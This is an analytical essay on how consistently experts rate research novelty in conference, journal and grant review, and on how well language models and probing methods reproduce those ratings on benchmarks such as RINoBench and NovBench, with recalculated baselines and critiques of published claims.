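The reviewers' scores lead to an estimate close to the journal figure. The two committees' average scores for a paper had a correlation of 0.575. If each committee had three reviewers, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a single reviewer a reliability of about 0.31. The correlation was 0.586 after the authors had replied and the reviewers had discussed the papers, so discussion did little to increase agreement between committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), by Corinna Cortes and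 Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, reanalyzes its data and concludes from a simulation that subjectivity in the reviewers' scores caused the inconsistency. *The Review Lottery* (2026) simulates pairs of committees from ICLR reviews and, with three reviewers per paper, reproduces the 2021 disagreement rate.

Experts agree least about the very best work. Two NeurIPS committees picked out 29 and 25 papers for talks and special mention, with three in common, which is only 8% better than chance. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of grant reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding in 81–82% of the weaker cases but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. Part of that gap may reflect how rare top scores are. Even so, the disagreement is a problem for anyone who wants experts to pick the few most novel ideas from a large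 pool.

### Overall verdicts on grant proposals

Agreement on grants is usually a little lower. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders, all on a scale from 1 to 7. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the funder. Averaging the scores from all of an application's reviewers raised reliability to between 0.50 and 0.65. To reach 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability, the funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application. Guthrie, Ghiga and Wooding (2017), in *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?*, cite single-reviewer figures of 0.19 to 0.23 from other funders, with one exception of 0.80 from a study that modelled more of the review process.

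The Foundation Dam, one of the Norwegian funders, had the lowest reliability (0.18) but also the smallest disagreements. Its reviewers' scores were on average only 0.54 points from the application's mean. Nearly all its applications received similar scores, so reviewers could give similar scores without agreeing on which applications were better.

The same effect may explain an apparent exception. Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, found very high agreement among the experts, usually three, who assessed each proposal to a European Union research programme. They suggest the proposals' high quality may be part of the reason. According to Hesselberg and colleagues, Pina and colleagues measured agreement by the average distance from the mean score, the same measure that made scores at the Foundation Dam look consistent.

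### Novelty scores for research ideas

Si and colleagues asked their reviewers to score novelty separately, so it can be studied directly. They paid 49 researchers $300 each to write a proposal within ten days on one of seven topics about prompting language models. Their program generated a proposal on the same topic for each human proposal. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in a common style, and the first author checked that this had not changed the content of the human ideas.

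The conditions favoured agreement. Of the 79 reviewers, 72 had already reviewed for major AI conferences or journals. Each reviewer received two to seven proposals on topics they had chosen, none from their own institution. On average, the reviewers rated their familiarity with the topic at 3.7 out of 5.

To measure agreement, Si and colleagues randomly split each idea's reviewers in half. They took the ideas that one half had put in the top or bottom quarter and checked whether the other half agreed. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, averaged over 20 splits, compared with 50% for guessing. Comparable figures were 66.0% for the NeurIPS 2021 experiment and 71.9% for ICLR in 2024. Si and colleagues think ideas are harder to judge than papers because they have no results. The comparison with NeurIPS is uneven because each idea had two to four reviewers, so each half had only one or two, while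 NeurIPS compared whole committees.

Si and colleagues describe the 56.1% as agreement on review scores but do not specify which of their five scores they used, so it may well refer to the overall score rather than to novelty.

Si and colleagues conclude that language models agree with experts less than experts agree with one another. Their best model scored 53.3% at telling the top quarter of the ideas from the bottom quarter, compared with 56.1% for the experts. The evidence is thin. All five model accuracies they report are whole multiples of one-sixtieth, which suggests a test on 60 ideas. In a test of that size, the gap between 53.3% and 56.1% is fewer than two ideas, and guessing would usually score anywhere from 37% to 63%. The models also had an easier target, because Si and colleagues compared them with the average of all of an idea's reviewers rather than half of them. On these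 figures, neither the models nor the experts did clearly better than guessing.

The novelty scores show limited agreement. For the 98 ideas made up of the human proposals and the AI proposals that the tournament selected, Liu and colleagues found a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.258 when they treated the scores as numbers and 0.236 when they used only the order of the scores. The left column of the next table gives their other results. The right column estimates how two reviewers' scores would compare if each had scored a different idea, assuming the scores roughly follow a bell curve with the spread that Si and colleagues published.

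| | Two reviews of the same idea | Two reviews of different ideas (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference | 1.80 points | 2.05 points |
| Identical scores | 19.6% | 15% |
| Within one point | 49.1% | 44% |

On average, two reviews of the same idea are expected to differ by only a quarter of a point less than two reviews picked at random. The alpha of 0.258 is below the average for journal reviewers and within the range for the Norwegian funders. Novelty thus seems about as hard to agree on as overall merit, but this evidence comes from a single study in one subfield of computer science.

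Agreement may also vary with the kind of idea. Comparing the spread of individual reviews with the spread of the ideas' average scores gives a rough estimate of reliability for each group of 49 ideas. The estimate is about 0.3 for the ideas the tournament selected and 0.1 for the human ideas, with no detectable reliability for the ideas the first author picked by hand. With so few ideas, each estimate could easily be off by 0.2, so the differences may be chance. Low reliability would make sense for the hand-picked ideas, though, because the first author had already removed those that looked weak.

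### Testing a claim about the ceiling

Liu and colleagues' automatic method correlated at 0.37 with the experts' average novelty scores. They argue that this "approaches the practical upper bound imposed by human disagreement", because a method cannot be expected to agree with an expert more than experts agree with each other.

The ceiling on a judge's correlation with a single expert is the square root of the reliability. With a reliability of 0.258, two experts have a correlation of about 0.26, while a judge that always gave the long-run average expert opinion would have a correlation of $\sqrt{0.258}\approx0.51$ with either of them. The ceiling is higher still for correlation with an average of several experts, which Liu and colleagues used.

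To calculate that ceiling, alpha can stand in for the reliability of one reviewer. Si and colleagues report 119 novelty scores for the human ideas and 109 for the AI ideas, or 228 scores for 98 ideas, which is about 2.33 per idea. The reliability of the average is then

$$r=\frac{2.33\times0.258}{1+1.33\times0.258}\approx0.45,$$

and the ceiling is $\sqrt{0.45}\approx0.67$. The lower alpha of 0.236 gives 0.65. A correlation of 0.37 is therefore about 55% of the maximum, and the claim does not hold. In the same comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 0.425, which is already higher than the result that supposedly approached the bound.

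The estimate of alpha is uncertain because it rests on only 98 ideas. A plausible range is roughly 0.10 to 0.42, which puts the ceiling between 0.45 and 0.79. Alpha would have to be about 0.06 for the ceiling to be 0.37.

It is reasonable to make the more modest claim that the method predicted the experts' average about as well as another expert would have. One additional expert would have an expected correlation of $\sqrt{0.258\times0.45}\approx0.34$ with the average of the others.

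Even this may overstate how well the method works, because the 98 ideas came from two sources. The experts' average scores were 0.76 points higher for the AI ideas than for the human ones. A program that gave every AI idea one score and every human idea a lower one would have a correlation of about 0.27 with the experts' scores, although it could not rank any two ideas from the same source. Calculating separate correlations for the human and AI ideas would show whether a judge can rank ideas within each source.

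### Why experts differ, and what more raters can fix

Reviewers know different parts of the literature. In Si and colleagues' study, some reviewers linked to earlier papers to explain a low novelty score. A reviewer who didn't know those papers would have had no reason to lower the score. Suppose a proposed idea already appears in a paper, and only one reviewer in three knows the paper. Those who know it give the idea a 3, and the others give it a 7. The average will be about 5.67, and adding reviewers will make it more stable without bringing it closer to 3.

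Sharing the paper would work better than adding reviewers, because everyone could then take it into account. But Hesselberg and colleagues warn that reviewers may defer to a confident colleague in discussion, so they can end up agreeing more without being more accurate.

Reviewers also focus on different parts of the work. In the opinion-pooling proposal, a reviewer who focuses on the technique sees a method from 1961, while one who focuses on the application may see a new way to handle conflicting sources. Each reviewer had to give a single novelty score and decide how much each part should count. Averaging over more reviewers evens out these individual preferences, but the result still depends on who the reviewers are. A panel of statisticians would probably give a lower average score than a panel of language researchers, even if both panels were large. Separate scores for the problem,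 the method and the combination would at least show where the reviewers disagree.

Some reviewers are harsher than others. Using more raters averages this out, and an organiser can also compare each score with the reviewer's own average, though this correction may have little effect. When Hesselberg and colleagues removed every reviewer's general leniency or strictness, disagreement fell by only about 1.5%. In Si and colleagues' study, each reviewer wrote fewer than four reviews on average, too few to tell a harsh reviewer from one who received weak ideas. But harshness doesn't explain their main result. The 70 reviewers who scored both human ideas and the tournament's AI ideas gave the AI ideas 0.94 points more for novelty on average, slightly more than the 0.80-point difference across all reviews.

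A reviewer's mood, or the proposal they read just before, can also change a score. These effects should largely cancel out over many independent reviews. Their size is unknown here, because separating a passing reaction from a settled opinion would require the same people to score the same ideas twice.

Reviewers with more expertise do not reliably agree more. In the Norwegian data, reviewers whom the funders chose for their specialist knowledge disagreed about 15% more than other reviewers, although they may also have received more complex applications. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* found that pairs with more expertise agreed on what deserved funding about as often as pairs with less. Even co-authors, who can hardly have misunderstood their own papers, disagree about them. Beygelzimer and colleagues describe a survey alongside the 2021 NeurIPS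 experiment in which co-authors who had written several papers together disagreed about a third of the time on which was better.

Some of this disagreement is useful. Bornmann and colleagues quote Langfeldt's view that low agreement may mean a panel represents a wide range of opinions about what makes research valuable. This is a good defence when reviewers disagree about whether a small difference from earlier work matters, but a poor one when they disagree because only one of them has read the earlier work.

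When a single reviewer's novelty scores have a reliability of 0.258, a panel would need twelve reviewers for its average score to reach a reliability of 0.80. It would need eight if single-reviewer reliability were 0.34, which is typical of journal reviewing.

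## What else goes into an expert's novelty score

Even a panel large enough to produce stable scores may give higher novelty scores for sound experiments, a fashionable topic or good results. Evidence on this comes from conference ratings, ideas that reviewers scored before and after someone carried them out, and the decisions of funders and journals.

### Novelty ratings and acceptance

Schopf and Färber's reference ratings come from an ICLR review form that had one field for technical novelty and significance and another for empirical novelty and significance. Because each field combined the two qualities, a reviewer who found a method new but unimportant had a reason to rate it lower.

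Liu and Zhai tested whether these ratings can be separated from a paper's overall quality. For each field, they took the 100 highest-rated and 100 lowest-rated papers on which reviewers closely agreed (a standard deviation of at most 0.5). The samples for the two fields overlap and contain 344 different papers. Any method that measures novelty should easily tell the highest-rated papers from the lowest-rated ones.

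They then ran eight automatic methods on the titles and abstracts, with a pool of earlier papers for comparison. Seven had correlations between −0.20 and 0.18 with the reviewers' ratings. The exception was RAG-Novelty, in which a language model receives the paper and a summary of similar papers and rates novelty from 1 to 10. Its correlation with the technical ratings was 0.69, which on its own looks like strong evidence that it can judge novelty.

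| | Technical novelty | Empirical novelty |
|---|---|---|
| High-rated papers that ICLR accepted | 88 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Low-rated papers that ICLR accepted | 1 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| Novelty group matches the decision | 93.5% | 97.0% |
| RAG-Novelty's correlation with the ratings | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| The same with another paper's evidence | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| The same among accepted papers only | 0.15 or less | 0.15 or less |

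The novelty groups' close match with ICLR's decisions undermines that evidence. A program that predicted acceptance perfectly without assessing novelty would put at least 93.5% of these papers in the right novelty group. RAG-Novelty predicted acceptance fairly well. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, it would rank the accepted one higher about 83% of the time.

Next, Liu and Zhai replaced the summary of similar papers that they gave RAG-Novelty with the summary for a randomly chosen paper. A method that compares a paper with earlier work should then do much worse, but the correlations hardly changed, so the supplied literature can't explain RAG-Novelty's success. The method also usually failed to lower its score when the pool contained an exact copy of the paper. The model must have relied on the title, the abstract and what it had learned in training. It could still have been judging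 novelty, because a model may have learned enough about a field in training not to need the summary.

The model might also have recognised the papers and remembered what happened to them, since ICLR's reviews are public. To check this, Liu and Zhai asked two other language models to predict acceptance from the original abstracts and from thoroughly reworded ones. GPT-5 mini ranked an accepted paper above a rejected one 86.5% of the time with the original abstracts and 84.6% with the reworded ones. When asked where the papers had appeared, it named ICLR for only 1.3% of them. Remembering the exact wording or the conference therefore explains little of its accuracy, although a model could learn a field's opinion of a paper without remembering where it appeared.

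Finally, Liu and Zhai kept only the accepted papers, and RAG-Novelty's correlation disappeared. They conclude that it had mainly been tracking quality. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because all but one of the accepted papers in each sample came from the high group (88 of 89 in the technical sample and 95 of 96 in the empirical sample), which left almost no difference in novelty ratings to predict.

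A short calculation shows how little the result means. Suppose a judge puts a high-group paper above a low-group paper with probability $A$ but cannot rank papers within either group. If the ratings within each group are tied, its correlation in the full sample is roughly

$$\rho_s\approx\frac{\sqrt3}{2}\,(2A-1).$$

RAG-Novelty's $A$ was 0.89 for technical novelty, which gives 0.68, almost exactly what Liu and Zhai observed. Such a judge would lose its correlation among the accepted papers whether it responded to novelty or to quality. To tell the two apart, researchers need many accepted papers with low novelty ratings and many rejected papers with high ones. The technical sample has one such accepted paper and twelve such rejected papers.

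The study shows that extreme ICLR ratings can't be used to tell whether a judge is assessing novelty or acceptance, but it cannot show why. Reviewers may give higher novelty marks to papers they like, or ICLR may accept papers because they are novel. Good researchers may also tend to produce work that is both new and sound. The consensus filter probably exaggerates the overlap between novelty and acceptance, because it removes papers on which reviewers disagreed.

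*What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025) reports that papers citing mostly older work receive lower scores for empirical novelty, while the effect on technical novelty is negligible. Reviewers may suspect that such papers have missed recent work, or papers with newer references may be about newer topics, where more remains to be found. A program trained on reviewers' novelty scores could predict them fairly well from the publication dates of the references.

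### Scores before and after the work is done

The reviewers in Si and colleagues' first study saw only proposals, so results could not influence them. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), the same three researchers, Si, Hashimoto and Yang, recruited 43 researchers to carry out 19 human ideas and 24 AI ideas from the first study. Each participant chose preferred topics, received a random idea without being told its source, and had three months to run the experiments and write a short paper. They could change experimental details but not the proposed method. Then 58 reviewers, who also did not know the sources, wrote 181 reviews of the papers and their code.

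The participants spent an average of 103 hours each. The abstract reports over 100 hours each, but the average was 93.7 hours for AI ideas and 112.6 for human ideas.

| Score (1 to 10) | Human ideas, before | After | Change | AI ideas, before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 |
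| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |

All four scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas. The AI ideas ended up scoring slightly lower, but with 43 projects those final differences could easily be due to chance.

The drop in effectiveness scores is easy to understand. The first reviewers had to guess whether a method would work, and some wrote that their score assumed successful experiments, while the second reviewers could see the results. The drop in novelty scores is harder to explain, because a disappointing result does not change how much a method differs from earlier work. Participants made about three changes per idea, such as using a different dataset or a newer model, but Si and colleagues checked that the core methods stayed the same.

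A generally stricter second panel doesn't explain the drop in the AI ideas' novelty scores, because it would have lowered the human ideas' scores too. Luck in the first scoring doesn't explain it either. Unusually high scores tend to fall when someone measures again, but these 24 AI ideas started at an average of 5.78, close to the averages of 5.64 and 5.81 for the two sets of AI ideas in the first study.

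However, the question changed between the two forms. On the first form, an 8 for novelty meant major differences from all existing ideas. On the second, an 8 also required fresh insights or approaches that significantly advance the topic, and a 10 required impact. A method that hardly beats a simple alternative does not advance a topic much, so poor results gave reviewers a reason to lower the novelty score. The cut-off for existing work also moved from July to December 2024, which gave reviewers five more months of papers to compare with an idea.

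The first judgements may also have been wrong. A proposal can describe an ordinary technique in impressive language, and a reviewer is more likely to recognise the technique in a finished paper with code. If the AI proposals did this more often, their scores would fall more. The study can't distinguish this explanation from the influence of the results. A third panel could read the finished papers with the results removed. If the AI ideas still scored a point lower, the first reviewers had probably overrated the novelty of the proposals. If the scores matched the original ones, the results had probably influenced the second reviewers.

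The first novelty scores also failed to predict the second ones. Their correlation was −0.02 among the AI ideas and −0.08 among the human ideas. Suppose both panels had measured the same thing, with the single-reviewer reliability of 0.258 estimated from the first study. The averages would then have reliabilities of about 0.45 and 0.59, because the second panel had about four reviewers per project, and their expected correlation would be

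$$\sqrt{0.45\times0.59}\approx0.52.$$

With so few ideas, the true correlation could be as high as 0.3, but 0.5 is unlikely. Either the two panels judged partly different things, or, when all the ideas come from one source, reviewers agree less than expected from the 0.258 figure.

Untested text can also look better than tested work. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, compared ideas that researchers had carried out with rewrites that nobody had tested. In a blind study, a judge with only the final text preferred the rewrite in 10 of the 26 pairs, and access to retrieved literature did not prevent this. Some of the rewrites may have been better ideas, so these choices are not necessarily errors.

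### Whether reviewers penalise novelty

Reviewers who like a paper may give it a higher novelty score, but novelty may also lower their opinion of it. Scientists have long complained that panels prefer safe projects. The main studies of this complaint calculate novelty from keywords or reference lists instead of using experts' novelty scores. They then compare it with the reviewers' verdicts or with the paper's later success.

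In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran an experiment inside a real grant competition at a US medical school. Researchers submitted 150 short proposals on hormone-related disease. The organisers randomly assigned 15 proposals to each of 142 evaluators, which produced 2,130 scores. Evaluators and applicants did not know each other's identities. The evaluators scored each proposal's likely impact on patients, care or research from 1 to 10.

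A librarian described each proposal with standard medical keywords, and Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty as the share of keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the PubMed database. After adjusting for features of the proposals and the applicants' records, they found that the most novel proposal would score 2.67 points lower than the least novel. But scores rose with novelty at low levels, and the penalty came mainly from the most novel fifth of proposals.

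The estimate is less secure than it may seem because it rests on few proposals. It uses only the 689 scores for proposals with full information on the applicant. At about 14 scores per proposal, those cover roughly 49 proposals, of which about ten would be in the most novel fifth. Boudreau and colleagues also could not assign novelty at random, and they acknowledge that very novel proposals may have had worse prospects, in which case low scores would be accurate.

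Boudreau and colleagues' result about expertise is stronger, because they did assign evaluators at random. Evaluators whose own research was furthest from a proposal scored it about one point higher than those whose research was closest. The researchers think this is because specialists notice more flaws.

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, studied 661,643 papers published in 2001. They looked for pairs of journals in a paper's reference list that no paper since 1980 had cited together, and gave more weight to pairs from distant fields:

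$$\text{Novelty}=\sum_{\text{new pairs}}(1-\cos_{ij}),$$

where $\cos_{ij}$ is close to 1 if earlier papers had cited journals $i$ and $j$ alongside the same other journals. A 2004 paper that combined an electron microscope with an automatic tissue slicer cited 19 journals, which form 171 pairs. Nine pairs were new, and the paper scored 5.79, enough for the top 1% of its field. All nine pairs involved one article in *Nature Materials*, so a single reference accounts for the whole score.

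Highly novel papers appeared in journals with a lower Impact Factor (a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles) than Wang and colleagues expected. They were also slower to attract citations. But according to a Social Science Space post based on the research, their odds of eventually becoming one of the 1% most cited papers in their field and year were 40% higher than those of comparable papers. The microscope paper did not reach the top 1% in biology until 2012.

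These results suggest that early citation counts undervalue novel work, but they provide little evidence about reviewers, because Wang and colleagues had only published papers and no record of reviewers' decisions. Journals with high Impact Factors may have rejected the novel papers, or the researchers may never have submitted them there. *Bias against Novelty in Science* (2016), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, nevertheless presents the study as a finding that peer evaluators are often too cautious.

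Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, had records of the decisions on 27,323 submissions to *Cell*, *Cell Reports* and 47 physics journals. Their measure also uses pairs of journals in the reference list, but it scores how unusual the pairs are rather than whether they are new. The journals accepted 32% of submissions on average, and the acceptance rate was 5.9 percentage points higher for the most novel fifth than for the least novel fifth.

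Editors were responsible for most of this advantage. Across the journals with data on reviewers' recommendations, reviewers did not clearly favour or disfavour novel papers, and they did not disagree more about them than about other papers. Among papers with equally favourable reviews, editors accepted the most novel fifth 7.0 points more often, and at *Cell* the difference was 18.1 points. Being conventional helped more than being novel, as papers whose typical journal pairs were the most common had a 19.9-point advantage over those whose pairs were the least common. Papers with a few unusual combinations in an otherwise familiar reference list were therefore the most likely to be accepted.

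The advantage of about six points for novel papers is much smaller than the gap at ICLR, where the acceptance rate was 87 to 94 points higher for papers with high novelty ratings than for those with low ratings. The two gaps are not directly comparable, because Liu and Zhai deliberately chose extreme cases and reference lists are a crude measure of novelty. Still, a preference that small would explain little of the near-perfect match between ratings and decisions at ICLR.

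Missing papers could have created some of the advantage for novel papers that Teplitskiy and colleagues found. They calculated novelty from published versions, so they had to leave out rejected papers they could not find in print elsewhere, including about half of *Cell*'s rejections. Suppose a journal receives 100 novel and 100 ordinary papers and accepts 20 of each. If researchers later find only 40 of the rejected novel papers but 60 of the rejected ordinary ones, the journal will appear to have accepted 33% of novel papers and 25% of ordinary ones, even though it accepted 20% of both.

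Teplitskiy and colleagues checked 2,778 *Cell* submissions for which they had both the original and the published version. The novelty scores of the two versions had a correlation of 0.75, and novelty at submission also predicted acceptance. This makes it less likely that revisions produced the result. The problem of missing papers remains, because every paper in the check had been published somewhere.

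The grant and journal studies can both be right. Their results may differ partly because of what each counts as very novel. By Wang and colleagues' measure, 89% of papers contain no new journal pair, and fewer than 1% contain more than five. A penalty on such rare papers could disappear in an average over the most novel fifth of a journal's papers. The studies also covered different decision-makers. Boudreau and colleagues studied evaluators' scores, while the preference for novelty at the journals came mainly from editors. The results conflict less when only reviewers are compared, because grant evaluators penalized novelty and journal reviewers were roughly neutral.

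Reviewers' response to novelty may also depend on whether the research has been done yet. Teplitskiy and colleagues cite a model by Gross and Bergstrom in which unbiased reviewers who value surprising findings still reject novel grant proposals but accept novel papers. Suppose reviewers give a surprising hypothesis a 20% chance of being true and a conventional one 80%. Before any experiments, the conventional project looks safer to fund. If good experiments then raise both probabilities to 95%, the surprising paper has changed the reviewers' belief by 75 percentage points and the conventional one by 15, so a journal that wants to publish informative results should prefer the surprising paper.

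The ideas in Si and colleagues' execution study went through both stages and do not follow this pattern. Before the experiments, reviewers rated the AI ideas higher than the human ideas for both novelty and overall merit. The AI ideas lost that advantage only after the results came in. This is weak evidence against the model, because the AI ideas also looked more effective on paper, and reviewers may have liked them for that reason.

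## How a language model scores novelty, and its errors

Experts' novelty scores are noisy and partly reflect other qualities of a paper, but developers have little else to test language models against. Schopf and Färber built one such test, RINoBench, from the ICLR ratings of 1,381 ideas.

### One judgement, step by step

One idea in RINoBench is to train neural networks to learn Green's functions, which mathematicians use to solve differential equations. The judging model reads a short description of the idea, along with the abstracts of works that the paper proposing it cites in its introduction and related-work section. Another language model wrote the description from the paper's title, abstract and reviewers' summaries.

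The prompt has the model summarise the idea's contributions, compare them with the earlier papers, and decide whether the idea adds something significant or is largely a variation. The model then writes two to four sentences of reasoning and picks one of five levels.

| Level | Meaning | Ideas in the test set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything in the idea already exists | 15 |
| 2 | A minor variation of existing work | 60 |
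| 3 | Known elements, perhaps in a new combination or context, or an incremental update | 87 |
| 4 | New elements that earlier work lacks | 81 |
| 5 | Highly innovative, and may open new research directions | 34 |

Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026) report in *Think-Probe-Respond* that Claude Opus 4.5 put the Green's functions idea at level 3, as a "somewhat novel synthesis" of well-established components. The reviewers' ratings had put it at level 1. According to the reference explanation, which a language model compiled from the reviewers' comments, the approach was already known and the contribution incremental.

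The model and the reviewers largely agreed on the facts but not on the level. The rubric mentions incremental updates under level 3, so it doesn't settle which level is right. The reviewers had never seen this rubric and used ICLR's own scales. Level 1 therefore means only that an idea's average rating fell in the lowest of five intervals, not that the reviewers thought everything in it already existed. Some of a model's errors may come from this mismatch between the rubric and the reviewers' scales rather than from misjudging the idea.

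The model also relies on the paper's account of earlier work. If the paper omits the closest precedent, the model can catch the omission only by recalling that precedent from training or, if it can search, by finding it in the literature.

### Results on RINoBench

The test should be easier than ordinary reviewing, because Schopf and Färber removed contested papers. They kept a submission only if all its ratings, across reviewers and both novelty fields, were within one point of each other. This cut 6,410 submissions to 3,535. Later checks on the citations, descriptions and explanations left 1,381, of which 277 form the test set.

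Schopf and Färber tested Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-R1, o3 and GPT-5. GPT-5 had the highest macro-F1, 17.2 out of 100, and an average error of 0.93 levels. None of the seven models identified any of the 15 level-1 ideas.

Schopf and Färber describe the average errors as relatively low, but they do not report what a program that ignores the ideas would score. The number of test ideas at each level is enough to calculate this. A program that always answers 3 has an average error of

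$$\frac{15\times2+60\times1+87\times0+81\times1+34\times2}{277}\approx0.86.$$

A program that picks one of the five levels at random gets an average F1 of about $0.4p/(0.2+p)$ for a level that contains a share $p$ of the ideas. Averaged over the five levels, that is 18.5 out of 100. In the next table, the figures for the three named models come from Schopf and Färber, and the others from calculations like these.

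| Judge | Macro-F1 | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers 3 | 9.6 | 0.86 |
| Always answers 4 | 9.1 | 1.03 |
| Tosses a coin between 3 and 4 | 15.1 | 0.95 |
| Picks any level at random | 18.5 | 1.44 |
| Picks at random, but uses each level as often as the reference does | 20.0 | 1.20 |
| Ranks all ideas perfectly, but gives the lower half a 3 and the upper half a 4 | 26.1 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9.5 | 1.04 |
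| o3 | 16.2 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5 | 17.2 | 0.93 |

GPT-5 has a larger average error than a program that always answers 3, and a lower macro-F1 than random guessing. Neither baseline beats it on both measures, but GPT-5 does only slightly better than a coin toss between 3 and 4. Llama 3.3 70B is almost indistinguishable from a program that always answers 4.

Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa later ran the same test on six other models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best macro-F1, 17.1. It and GPT-5.4 each had an average error of 0.8, slightly lower than always answering 3 would give.

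Schopf and colleagues describe Gemini 3 Pro as an exception that sometimes recognised ideas at levels 1 and 5, with an F1 of 9.8 for each. The other five models had an F1 of zero at both extremes. However, the five F1 scores reported for Gemini 3 Pro average 17.3, while its reported macro-F1 is 15.3. The average would match the macro-F1 if one of the two 9.8s were zero, so one of them may be a misprint.

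### Why the scores cluster in the middle

Models mostly answer 3 or 4 in these tests. Schopf and Färber think the models look for some novelty in every idea, even when there is none. That fits the scores for level-1 ideas, but a model that simply flattered authors would also give many 5s, and five of the seven models in the original test did not correctly identify a single level-5 idea.

Hedging better explains the results at both ends of the scale. If a judge has no idea which level is right, answering 3 gives an expected error of 1.2 levels, while answering 1 or 5 gives an expected error of 2. A cautious judge will therefore avoid the extremes unless the evidence is strong. The rubric's wording adds to this tendency because level 3 describes ideas that combine known approaches or apply them in a new context, as almost any machine-learning idea does.

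The models must be putting many ideas in the wrong order, as well as avoiding extreme scores. Avoiding extremes can hide real ability, since a judge could rank every idea correctly and still use only two levels. But such a judge would have a macro-F1 of 26.1 and an average error of 0.53 (see table), and the models do much worse than that.

The bias matters most when a developer uses the score to discard old ideas. A rule that rejects ideas scored at level 1 would have caught none of the 15 level 1 ideas in the original test. Rejecting level 2 as well would not have helped much, because GPT-5's F1 for level 2 was 16.7 and the other six models scored 5.6 or less.

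### Reading a judgement from inside the model

Schopf and colleagues argue that the models contain more information about an idea's novelty than their scores reflect. Their method, Think-Probe-Respond, is meant to extract this information from a model's hidden state, the list of numbers the network computes as it produces each piece of text.

In the "think" step, the model reads the idea, the related papers and descriptions of the five levels without their numbers, and reasons about them. When the reasoning ends, a program takes the hidden state $h$ from the network's last layer. In the "probe" step, a simple statistical classifier turns $h$ into a probability for each level. In its usual form, this classifier is

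$$P(\text{level } c)=\frac{e^{w_c\cdot h+b_c}}{\sum_{k=1}^{5}e^{w_k\cdot h+b_k}},$$

where the classifier learns the weights $w_c$ and constants $b_c$ from RINoBench's 1,104 training ideas. In the "respond" step, the program adds the description of the predicted level to the model's text, and the model continues with a justification. The language model itself does not change.

Schopf and colleagues tried this on nine open models of 4 to 70 billion parameters. Macro-F1 ranged from 20.0 for Qwen3 4B to 25.2 for Gemma 3 27B, which was on average 22% higher than the best alternative method for each model. The classifier also correctly identified some ideas at levels 1 and 5, although with the three Qwen3 models it never did so for level 1.

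The gain looks smaller beside the baselines. Guessing scores at random, with the same frequencies as the reference, gives a macro-F1 of 20.0 on average and would usually land between about 16 and 24 on a test of this size. Only two of the nine results are above that range. The average errors were 1.0 to 1.1, lower than the 1.20 expected from random guessing but higher than the 0.86 from always answering 3. Schopf and colleagues fairly object to judging their method by average error because it rewards middling answers, but a user who wants scores close to the experts' would still do better by always answering 3.

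Where the classifier reads the hidden state also matters. Schopf and colleagues compared ten positions in the model's text, from the start of its reasoning to the end of its answer. Averaged over the nine models, macro-F1 was 22.3 at the end of the reasoning and between 18.2 and 20.0 at the other nine positions. They think this suggests that the judgement forms as the model reasons. But nine of the ten positions did no better than guessing, and the comparison used the same test ideas as the main results, so the best position's lead may be partly luck.

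Even a clear improvement would not prove that the language model contains information about novelty that its answers don't reflect. Unlike a prompted model, the classifier saw 1,104 ideas with their reference levels, so it could learn how often each level occurs and which features of an idea go with high ratings. Schopf and colleagues partly answer this objection by fine-tuning the models on RINoBench's training ideas (adjusting their weights), which worked less well than the classifier. A more direct check would train the same classifier on a simple numerical summary of the idea's text. If that classifier did equally well, there would be no reason to think the language model contains such information.

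The model writes its justification after the program has supplied the verdict, so the justification may be a defence of the verdict rather than the reason for it. With Gemma 3 4B, about 40% of the arguments in the justifications had no support in the idea or the related papers.

### Good reasons and bad scores

The models' explanations resemble the reviewers', which is part of the case for hidden knowledge. By Schopf and Färber's measure, GPT-5 covered 90% of the reviewers' arguments about what was already known and 86% of their arguments about what was new.

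These figures probably overstate the resemblance. Schopf and Färber removed an idea from the set if its reference explanation contained an argument without support in the idea or the cited abstracts. The remaining arguments were therefore all available to the model in its input, while those that depended on a reviewer's wider reading were gone. Their formula is also generous:

$$\text{Recall}=\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\text{model's arguments that the reference supports}}{\text{arguments in the reference}}\right).$$

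Suppose the reviewers made two points, and the model makes the first point twice in different words and misses the second. Both of its arguments have support, so its recall is 100%.

*NovBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a stricter test, gave a very different result. The researchers collected reviewers' comments on the novelty of 1,684 papers from EMNLP 2023, a conference on language processing. They gave models each paper's description of what was new, taken from its introduction, and asked for positive, neutral and negative comments. A reviewer's point counted as covered if one of the model's comments scored high enough on a numerical measure of similarity in meaning. The best general-purpose model, GPT-4o, covered 24% of the points, and the best model trained on peer reviews covered 27%.

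The claim that models reason like experts depends heavily on which arguments a study keeps and how it counts them, as the gap between 90% and 24% shows. Neither figure is the true one. The models in NovBench had less information, because most of them saw only the authors' claims, and a fixed similarity threshold will miss some paraphrases.

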